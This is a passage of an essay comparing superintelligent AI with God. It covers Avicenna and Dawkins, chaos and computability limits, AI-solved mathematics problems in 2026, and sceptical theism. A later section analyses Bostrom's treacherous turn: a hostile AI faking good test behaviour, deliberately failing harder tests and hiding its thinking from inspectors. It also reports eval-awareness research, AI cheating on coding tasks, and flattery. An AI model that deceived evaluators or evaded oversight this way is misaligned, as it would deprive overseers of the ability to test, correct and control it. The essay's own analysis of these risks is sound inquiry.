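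Shermer's law is a problem for anyone who would identify God by miracles. A finite display, however impressive, can't show that a being's power is infinite, and no experiment could show that it has no maker. Nobody could observe most of the attributes that separate God from a machine. Classical theists can reply that they never relied on miracles to identify God. Avicenna, for example, argued for a necessary being from the fact that anything exists. The law is also weaker for machines than for aliens, because a machine's makers leave records of their work. It might become stronger after a few centuries, if people lost those records or the machine rewrote them.

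In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist and atheist Richard Dawkins says that alien civilisations with godlike abilities very likely exist, but that they would not be gods. The difference lies "not in their properties but in their provenance", an answer Avicenna might have recognised. Dawkins argues that minds are complicated, and that complicated things come into existence late, through a gradual process such as evolution. An artificial superintelligence would also owe its existence to such a process, though indirectly, since evolution produced the engineers.

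Dawkins and the theologians therefore agree that a machine's origin disqualifies it from being God, but disagree about whether anything qualifies. Dawkins argues that a God able to design a universe would have to be even more complicated than the universe, and so would need explaining too. Theists answer that God has no parts and so is not complicated. Every mind studied so far has a great many parts, which supports Dawkins, but theists do not claim that God is a mind of that kind.

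This view helps explain a joke that Epstein remembers from his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi. Wine used to say that there was no God, but "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future". If having an origin disqualifies a god, anything that comes into existence later can only resemble one.

### The makers of a simulated world

Simulation is the hardest case for the theist, because a simulator would have created the world its inhabitants live in. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom wrote that the people running such a simulation would be like gods to those inside it, with the kind of knowledge and control that Moravec's machines would have over their re-creations of history. Uyar expects a superintelligence to create virtual worlds and set their laws.

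A programmer has even some of God's stranger attributes in relation to the world she simulates. If she pauses the simulation for a week between two of its seconds, the inhabitants notice nothing, so she is in some sense outside their time. If she switches it off, they cease to exist, which is close to how classical theists think we depend on God. But she can still get ill, and she knows hardly any of the numbers in the computer's memory, though she could look up any of them. Bostrom adds that the simulators may themselves be simulated, and would then have to worry about what their own makers thought of them.

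The philosopher David Chalmers suggests in *Reality+* (2022) that if we live in a simulation, its creator might be a teenager with a powerful computer, or a scientist running millions of worlds and recording the results. Such a person could create us and control us completely without being good or wise, and Chalmers sees no reason to worship them. He doubts that even a kind simulator would deserve worship.

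A being that was itself made can still have nearly unlimited power over others, and the comparison with a god can hold for that kind of power. We would start in a better position than simulated people, because we would have existed before the machine and it would have to gain power over us, but this advantage would matter little once it had done so.

### What worship is for

Whether a machine could deserve worship is harder to settle, because people worship for different reasons. If worship is gratitude to the source of our existence, we could not owe it to something we built. Simulated people might owe it to their simulator. But the philosophers Tim Bayne and Yujin Nagasawa have questioned whether creating someone is enough to deserve their worship, since we can be deeply grateful to our parents without worshipping them.

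Worship may instead be the right response to perfect goodness. A machine would then deserve worship only if it were perfectly good, and a very good machine would deserve the admiration we give very good people. The Vatican also holds that worship satisfies a longing for meaning, which only communion with God can truly satisfy. A machine might relieve that longing for a while, which the Vatican would consider part of the danger.

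But much worship has had a more practical purpose. People have made offerings to get rain or avoid plague, and a powerful machine that could be persuaded to help would suit this purpose quite well. It is less clear that this would make the machine deserve worship, because people also bring gifts to warlords, who don't deserve it.

Practical worship suits limited gods better, and the theistic objection loses most of its force against them. Zeus, for example, was not uncreated, all-knowing or impassible. He had parents. In the *Iliad* his wife Hera distracts him and has him put to sleep so that he misses part of the Trojan War, and in Hesiod's poems Prometheus steals fire from him. Greek myth even allowed a manufactured being some share in divinity. Talos, the bronze giant built by the god Hephaestus, had a single vein filled with ichor, the fluid that ran in the gods.

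Uyar's closest comparison is probably with the gods of Mesopotamia, who depended on people for their daily food and care. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, they go hungry when a flood stops the sacrifices, and crowd like flies around the first sacrifice afterwards. A machine that needed technicians and electricity could be about as powerful as such a god and just as dependent. Zeus had a clear advantage over such a machine because he could not die.

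Someone who calls a machine godlike, meaning that it is like Zeus, may therefore be right, and the claim that God exists necessarily does not refute them. The comparison still leaves open how people should treat the machine. In Hesiod, Zeus responds to the theft of fire by sending Pandora, whom Hephaestus had made out of clay, to bring trouble to humankind. The Greek poet Xenophanes complained in the sixth century BC that Homer and Hesiod had attributed to the gods everything shameful among people, including theft, adultery and deceit. Many Greeks sacrificed to Zeus anyway, but it would have been reckless to infer from their worship that he could be trusted.

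## How much a machine could know

A machine could know far more than people and still be a long way from knowing everything. Zeus knew more than any mortal, but Hera still tricked him in the *Iliad*. Someone who knows a million prime numbers is far ahead of someone who knows ten, but both have infinitely many left to learn. Arguments about superintelligence often conflate the claim that a machine could greatly exceed human ability with the claim that it could approach omniscience.

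Moravec's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears require only that machines could surpass people, whereas a comparison with God's knowledge requires much more. Machines cannot surpass people at some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly.

### Small errors that grow

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. It would need exact measurements, but real measurements always contain small errors, and in a chaotic system those errors grow exponentially. If d is the time an error takes to double, e is the error at the start, and a is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, then

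length of useful forecast = d × log₂(a/e)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. Real weather is probably even harder to predict, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks.

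Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how fast errors grow when a ball bounces among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and stand 5 centimetres apart. Two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart, hit a disk's curved edge at slightly different angles. They leave in directions that differ by twice as much, and drift further apart before the next bounce. The distance between them grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If they start an atom's width apart, after 12 bounces the gap is at least 5¹², or about 244 million, times larger. It is then about 2.4 centimetres, enough for one ball to hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it.

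Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is probably too strict, since physicists who detect gravitational waves measure heavy mirrors moving by far less than an atom's width. But the exact number hardly matters, because placing the ball ten million times more precisely would add only ten bounces to the prediction.

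Chaos limits what a machine can predict more than what it can do. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that brings it back. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which swings chaotically but can be held upright by shaking its support fast enough. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who still carry out plans in the same chaotic world. AI Impacts adds that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will very probably be higher than in January.

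### What no program can compute

Even with perfect measurements, there would be some questions that no computer can answer by a general method. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing asked whether one program could examine any other and always predict correctly whether it would finish or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will finish and finishes if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

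Turing proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, which also makes AIXI impossible to compute. Individual cases can still be settled. A program that only prints "hello" obviously stops, and a cleverer machine could settle many cases that people can't.

A more exotic kind of computer would probably not help. Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics describes every physical process. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. The thesis is well supported but unproven, so new physics could overturn it.

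Mathematicians' usual methods cannot answer some surprisingly small questions. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with n internal states can take if it eventually stops. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2016 the computer scientists Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson showed that the value of BB(8000) cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. According to Aaronson (2026), a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had extended the result down to BB(230) by 19 October.

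The usual way to show that a set of axioms can't settle the value of BB(230) is to design a machine of that size that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who could prove the value from them could, in principle, run the machine for that many steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would, and this would prove from the axioms that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to believe them.

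Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Fox disputes that this follows for every trait one might want in a machine. Even where it does, engineers only have to judge the machine they are building, and they can choose a design that is easier to check.

### Machines that predict themselves

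The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that applies even to a machine with unlimited computing power. His paper *Physical limits of inference* (2007) treats anything that predicts, observes or remembers as an "inference device". A device has a setup, which includes the question it must answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device infers a fact about the world, such as tomorrow's temperature, if for each possible value some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" The guarantee must hold in every history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

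Wolpert proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. One example is "Will your answer be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. Scientific American compares the proof to the liar's paradox, the sentence "This statement is false." The result does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it would hold even if someone had written the correct answer into the device's program beforehand.

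This is a very small gap in a machine's knowledge. Wolpert also proved that for any given fact, some possible device infers it, so a second machine might easily predict what the first would answer.

The limit is more serious when two machines try to predict each other. Suppose that A and B are independent, meaning that any setup of A is compatible with any setup of B. Wolpert proved that they cannot both infer each other. If they could, somebody could set A to give the same answer as B, and B to give the opposite answer to A. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different. In Good's story of rival American and Russian machines, at least one could never be sure what the other would conclude.

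Wolpert also defined a stronger relation, in which one device can emulate another. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B, A has setups that force B into that setup and guarantee a correct answer about B's conclusion, however the question is asked. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not independent. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later version of the theory, keeps this result.

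Taken together, these are what Wolpert called, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem. He counts a device as having free will if the setups of the other devices never restrict its own. The theorem has two parts:

- A reality can contain at most one device that has free will and can predict, recall or observe all the other devices with guaranteed complete accuracy.
- A reality can contain at most one universal device, meaning one that strongly infers every other device and infers every other fact in that reality.

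"At most one" universal device allows for none, and Wolpert's companion result, the "intelligent design theorem", makes it very unlikely that a real machine could be the one. Wolpert shows that a universal device with a copy must be infinite, and the same machine a minute later counts as a copy. He also shows that a physical device could be universal only at a single moment. Since every data centre is finite, none could qualify.

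All these theorems apply only to a device that is part of the universe it predicts. The distinction between creator and creature, which was so important to Avicenna, therefore matters for prediction too, because the theorems do not apply to the God of classical theism or to a programmer who predicts a simulated world from outside it.

### The price of a calculation

Any calculation also takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each instruction erased 64 bits, the machine could carry out about 10²⁰ instructions a second, roughly a million times Moravec's later estimate for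 the brain. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better.

Energy also limits how fast a machine can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h clearly different states a second, where h is Planck's constant. Seth Lloyd used this limit in 2000 to calculate that a one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, at a temperature of several hundred million degrees.

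Even that computer would struggle with a problem solvable only by trying every combination. In a year it could try every setting of about 193 on-off switches, if each setting took one operation. A second computer of the same kind would add only one switch. Physics allows computers far more powerful than the brain, but even they couldn't make exhaustive search practical for large problems. Much of what a machine could work out therefore depends on whether hard problems have shortcuts.

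### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. Given a list of rules about n switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on", the problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2ⁿ settings.

The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts think the answer is no. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the stronger claim that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n true-or-false variables takes at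 least 2^(cn) time in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double that minimum.

Arguments that certain problems would stay out of reach of any machine often assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) gives the running time of the algorithm that OpenAI's model found as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n). The fraction log log n/√(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent ends up below cn for any positive constant c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

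In practice this changed almost nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination, and so saves no time, until the number of switches or rules reaches about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. The conclusions people drew from the hypothesis may also still be true for other reasons.

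The refutation matters more for its effect on experts' confidence. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow's fellow blogger Gasarch (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier explaining that people believed this hypothesis and two others mainly because many had looked for faster methods and failed. AI refuted all three within a month. One of the others concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The fastest known method took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and an Anthropic model found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps. Experts had thought even this was impossible, so decades of human failure are apparently weaker evidence of impossibility than they seemed.

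The same note gives a better reason for believing that P and NP differ. If 3-SAT had a quick solution, so would every problem in NP, and people in many fields have failed to find quick solutions to thousands of them. AI has also confirmed that some problems are hard. In October OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

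P versus NP remains open. If P equaled NP and someone found a practical algorithm, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. That would come closer to mathematical omniscience than anything else in computer science, but it would still leave BB(230) unsettled. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, thinks AI already supplies much of what people had hoped to get from such an algorithm, and finds it increasingly hard to name practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that still need one.

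### Theorems that people had missed

*Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts that on 1 September 2026 Gasarch told Fortnow he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. They agreed that this might take a while. A week later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations break down after a finite time.

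On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 more major open problems. Aaronson reports that its model had tried about 4,000, with around three hours of heavy computing on each. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt in August on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The attempt did improve a related result. In November a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis.

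*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians badly wanted to solve these problems, so the count is very strong evidence that mathematical ability can go well beyond that of the best people.

It is much weaker evidence that a machine could approach omniscience. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October. Three hours is not long, and a later model would presumably solve more of them, but people already knew how to state these problems. Knowing a theorem about fluids is also different from knowing what a particular fluid will do, and the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't make it possible to forecast a storm two months ahead.

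### Work without an answer key

Results outside mathematics have been less impressive. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, though, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

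On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This probably explains some of the other weaknesses, because a model that can't recognise a better answer has little reason to keep looking for one.

In mathematics, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one whose proof passes a computer's check. Developers can also train a model on a huge number of problems and reward it only when its proof passes. Nobody has a similar check for whether a research question is worth asking, which helps explain the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks.

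Epoch's test is small, and one organisation's standards may be unusual. The test also can't reveal a ceiling on machine ability, since Epoch's employees do better, which shows that better performance is possible. It does show that a machine can be far above people in one field while being below competent professionals in another. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the Riemann hypothesis that AI must now be superhuman at research in general.

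### Results that would change the picture

An experiment could show that Turing's or Wolpert's theorem doesn't apply to some real device, though it couldn't overturn the theorem itself. A physical process that reliably computed something no ordinary computer can, or a fast, practical algorithm for 3-SAT, would greatly strengthen the case for a nearly omniscient machine. A proof that P and NP differ would weaken that case, although machines could still do very well on the particular problems people care about, as existing 3-SAT programs often do.

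Some people doubt that there is much room above human ability outside mathematics. Progress on open-ended work would be evidence against that view. Epoch could repeat its test with new tasks, or experts could choose between research proposals without knowing which came from machines, and then see which ones produced something useful. If the machines' proposals did better for several years and in several fields, the doubters would have to change their minds.

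Forecasting human affairs may be the best test of the view that there is room to surpass humans in every field, since neither side can prove its case mathematically there. Suppose that successive models, given the same information, correctly predicted 70, 75, 77.5 and 78.75 per cent of close elections. They would seem to be approaching a limit of 80 per cent, and a far more intelligent model would hardly do better. If the best human forecasters already scored 78 per cent on the same elections, even a superintelligence that could prove far more theorems than they could would have almost no advantage over them at this task.

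## Whether people could judge a mind far above their own

Anyone can check a machine's election forecast against the result, but its aims are much harder to check, because a well-meaning machine and a hostile one waiting for its chance might behave the same way for years. Many people who fear superintelligence conclude that good behaviour would prove very little. Some philosophers of religion make a similar argument about God, but to explain away apparent evil rather than apparent good.

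### Reasons we might not see

The God of classical theism would know about any suffering, could prevent it and would want to. Terrible things happen anyway, which is the problem of evil. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe gave one of the most influential modern versions, using the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out his argument roughly like this:

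1. There is some intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something just as bad.
2. A perfectly good, all-knowing being would prevent any such suffering it could.
3. So no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.

Most philosophers accept the second premise, so the dispute is mainly about the first. Rowe defended it by arguing that, however hard people think about the fawn, they cannot find any good that required its death. Nobody's free choice caused the suffering, and nobody became a better person by watching it.

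Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited for this to show much. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra, who revived the reply in 1984, called Rowe's step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Failing to see something is good evidence of its absence only if you would probably have seen it had it been there. If you look around a living room and see no elephant, you can conclude that there isn't one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes a doctor who drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. The needle would have looked the same with bacteria on it.

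Wykstra thought we were in the doctor's position. A baby cannot judge its parents' plans for its life, and the gap between God's mind and ours would be at least as large. Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, makes the point by comparing it to sampling. Someone who has grown only habaneros should not draw conclusions about all hot peppers. Likewise, we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are typical of all the goods there are. Neither argument shows that God had a reason to let the fawn burn, and an atheist could accept both.

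But the same reasoning may lead to unacceptable conclusions. If God could have unknown reasons for allowing the fawn's death, God could also have unknown reasons for deceiving us about the age of the Earth or the existence of an afterlife. The reasoning might even affect how people should act. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. If you have no idea whether the suffering serves some greater good, it is hard to say why you should call an ambulance.

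One reply from sceptical theists is that God has commanded people to help, but that works only if people can trust God's commands, and the worry about deception puts this in doubt. A better reply is that the good may come from God leaving the rescue to people. A parent may let a child hand in bad homework so that the child learns responsibility, but the child still ought to do the homework.

### The treacherous turn

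John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, noticed the same kind of reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) starts from an obvious reply to Bostrom's warning. People could keep a new machine in a closed, simulated environment, test it in many realistic situations, and release it only if it behaved well in all of them.

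Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a hostile machine clever enough to understand the test would pass it in order to get out, and would show its real aims only when it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. Bostrom also imagines a machine that lets people destroy it because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

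Danaher argues that the two debates have the same structure:

| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A perfectly good God exists | A superintelligence could be a grave danger |
| Objection | Some suffering looks pointless | The machine looks safe in tests |
| Reply | God may have reasons beyond our grasp | The machine may have aims beyond our view |

He admits three differences. First, God has the greatest possible power and intelligence, while the machine would only have a great deal of both. Second, God made everything, so anything in the world might be evidence of what God is like, whereas people watching a machine in a closed environment see only how it behaves there. Third, the sceptical theist doubts that apparent evil is really evil, while Bostrom's doubt is about apparent kindness.

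Bostrom also has a more specific reason for doubt than sceptical theists do, which is that a hostile machine would gain by looking friendly. Sceptical theists rely on our general ignorance and don't need to claim that God has a motive to mislead us. Bostrom's reasoning is closer to that of an employer who discounts good manners at a job interview because the applicant has an obvious motive for them, which requires no general theory about the limits of the human mind.

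### Absurd or alarming

If a clever enough machine could fake any test result, no test could show that it was safe. If it could also hide its intelligence, one of the machines already in use might be doing so and biding its time. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that had won a television quiz.

Danaher thinks people could draw either of two opposite conclusions from this. One is that Bostrom should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn because it leads to an absurd belief. Engineers constantly infer from a machine's record that it is safe, and this has worked fairly well. Danaher compares Bostrom with David Hume, who pointed out that the sun's having risen every day so far does not prove that it will rise tomorrow. Hume was right, but nobody plans for the sun not to rise. On this view, AI might still be dangerous, but careful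 testing would again provide some evidence of safety.

The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and not nearly worried enough. People should then shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already fooled them. The benefits of AI would be no reason to continue, because a machine with a long-term plan might well provide benefits at first. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions. He thinks the answer depends on whether people should act on a scenario that is merely possible, or only on one that is likely.

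The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the case for absurdity. People can distrust a swindler's record of repayment without doubting that the sun will rise, because the swindler repays the first few loans to get a larger one, and there is no such motive behind the sunrise.

The charge of absurdity has come up again in the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They wrote that an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it to say that sort of thing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that the same could be said of anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The three describe the book's method as closer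 to theology than to science. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

Suspecting that a colleague's cookies are poisoned is a good example of misplaced suspicion. Bringing cookies proves almost nothing, since a poisoner would bring them too. The suspicion is misplaced mostly because poisoners are extremely rare and we have a lifetime's experience of people, which is far more than anyone has of superintelligent machines.

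Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that no evidence seems to count against the theory. To support their view, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems, including cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. If such behaviour makes hostile aims more probable, its absence must make them less probable, a rule Yudkowsky himself explained in 2007. The rule doesn't determine the size of the decrease, which may be very small.

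### A hundred clean tests

The rule of probability that measures how much believers' opinions are worth as evidence can do the same for a clean record. If the tests are independent of one another,

odds of good aims after n clean tests = odds before × (P(pass, if good) / P(pass, if hostile))ⁿ

Suppose we start with even odds that a machine has good aims rather than hostile ones, and that a machine with good aims always passes our tests. If a hostile machine always passes too, each pass multiplies the odds by 1, so they are still even after a million tests.

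Now suppose that a hostile machine slips in 1 per cent of tests. Its chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The odds of good aims rise to 1 to 0.37, which is a probability of about 73 per cent. Other slip rates give very different results:

| How often a hostile machine slips | Probability of good aims after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
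| 1 test in 10,000 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 1 test in 100 | 73% | Over 99.99% |

Both of Danaher's extreme conclusions come from the top row. With any slip rate above zero, enough independent tests would clear a good machine, so the dispute is about how high the rate is. Researchers can study the rate for the machines they have, but it is harder to know for a machine that nobody has built yet, and a cleverer one would presumably slip less often. If the rate fell tenfold with each generation, 100 tests that were fairly informative about one machine would be nearly useless two generations later.

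The starting odds matter as well. Rowe also began at even odds when he calculated how much evil counts against God, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers disputed this "level playing field". With a slip rate of 1 per cent, 100 clean tests would raise a 10 per cent probability that the machine was good to only 23 per cent, and a 90 per cent probability to 96 per cent. The starting odds also explain why Watson need not frighten anyone, since a quiz program is so unlikely to have secret plans that nobody needs a test to rule them out.

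The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests are independent. Suppose one hostile machine in a hundred reveals its hostility in the first test and the other ninety-nine never do. Passing the first test then raises the probability that a machine has good aims from 50 to about 50.3 per cent, and passing further tests doesn't raise it any more.

Some sceptical theists say the same about suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with the sunrise. One sunrise rules out the theory that the Earth circles the sun with the same side always facing it, but even ten thousand more would not count against the theory that the Earth also spins. Similarly, one unexplained horror may rule out a God who always explains himself, but later horrors of the same kind are little evidence against a God who usually doesn't. A hundred varied tests of a machine are therefore probably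 more useful than a thousand similar ones.

Good machines can also fail tests, because they misunderstand them or are incompetent. If they failed as often as hostile machines, we could learn nothing about a machine's aims from a pass. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that models often recognise tests and occasionally change their behaviour in response. But all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas a machine trying to look safe would do better in the tests.

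### Opening the machine

Theologians can study God only through what God has supposedly done or revealed, but engineers can look inside a machine, run copies of it in many situations, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The copies are especially useful because engineers can test each one without it knowing what happened to the others, whereas a human suspect remembers earlier interviews. These advantages considerably weaken the analogy with sceptical theism.

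Bostrom doubts that inspecting a machine's thinking would be enough. He suggests that a machine clever enough to suspect surveillance would "adjust its thinking accordingly". But it would first have to think of doing so. He concedes that inspectors might briefly be able to see that thought, at what he calls the moment of the conception of deception, but they might not get another chance if they missed it.

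It is uncertain how long people will keep this advantage. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Anyone who relies on the difference between machines and gods should therefore want developers to preserve it.

Barnett and colleagues expect people to have plenty of time to correct mistakes, because they think machines will go through a long period of being able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare this to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time they are used on a machine strong enough to do so.

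Gradual progress would help with the treacherous turn in particular. A machine that was hostile but not yet very clever would probably misjudge its strength and turn on people too early, or deceive them unconvincingly. If capabilities rose slowly, people should see some clumsy attempts before a competent one, and a long series of machines with no such attempts would be real evidence of good aims. If capabilities jumped, the first attempt might succeed, and people would have had no earlier failures to warn them.

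### What the ants could not ask for

People might find it hard to judge even an honest, friendly and obedient machine, because they might not understand the choices it could offer them. No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the problem by imagining that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view.

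In the first memoir, the humans are very good at building bridges for the ants' colonies and spearing anteaters, but they never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies for the pleasure of killing them. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

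The ants could try to prevent this with restrictions, but every restriction costs them something:

- Humans who may study in their spare time but must keep to their usual tasks identify the deadly fungus and do nothing about it.
- Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection.
- Humans who may act only in ways the ants would recognise lead sick ants away from the colony, but cannot use an antifungal.
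- Humans who may do anything except alter the ants' way of life fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, which do not know what a planet is.

In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, much as Yudkowsky's machine would have done for people. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real ant. The council may be choosing what it thinks is good for the ants.

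More testing would not solve this problem. The humans who may only give information never lie, so the ants could check a million of their reports about food and find every one accurate. They still would not learn that a cure for the fungus was possible.

People have some advantages over ants. They know there are things they don't understand, and they can ask for an explanation or for more time. They can also judge some results without understanding the method, as patients do when a drug they could never have invented makes them better. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough help, could follow anything important a superintelligence did, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they could. He points out that a century after physicists developed quantum mechanics, people still have little intuitive grasp of it.

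He also suspects that many researchers who talk about aligning superintelligence are thinking of a more modest machine, one far better than people at some things or simply much faster. Their work may be valuable for that machine but of little use for one as far above us as we are above ants. He suggests that aligning the second kind really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. He takes some comfort from computer science, where people often find decent solutions to problems they cannot solve perfectly.

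One of those philosophical problems is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, though by the orthogonality thesis it need not care about them. Conitzer asks what people should do if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out so that a society of lizards could fill the universe. They would then be in much the same position as the sceptical theist, faced with an apparent horror for which a far greater mind might have a good reason. But if they could not understand its reasons, they would fail to see a good one whether or not it existed, so their ignorance would not be an argument for going along with it. They would do better to refuse, because extinction is irreversible and refusing would let them reconsider later.

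## What the comparison does to expectations and policy

Ministers and voters mostly learn about superintelligence from short phrases in speeches and headlines. They have understood the warning in "godlike AI" if it makes them think of a machine that people might be unable to control, but it has misled them if they expect a machine that knows everything or can safely be trusted with everything. Psychologists have studied how people connect gods with machines, but they have rarely tested the effect of the word "godlike" itself.

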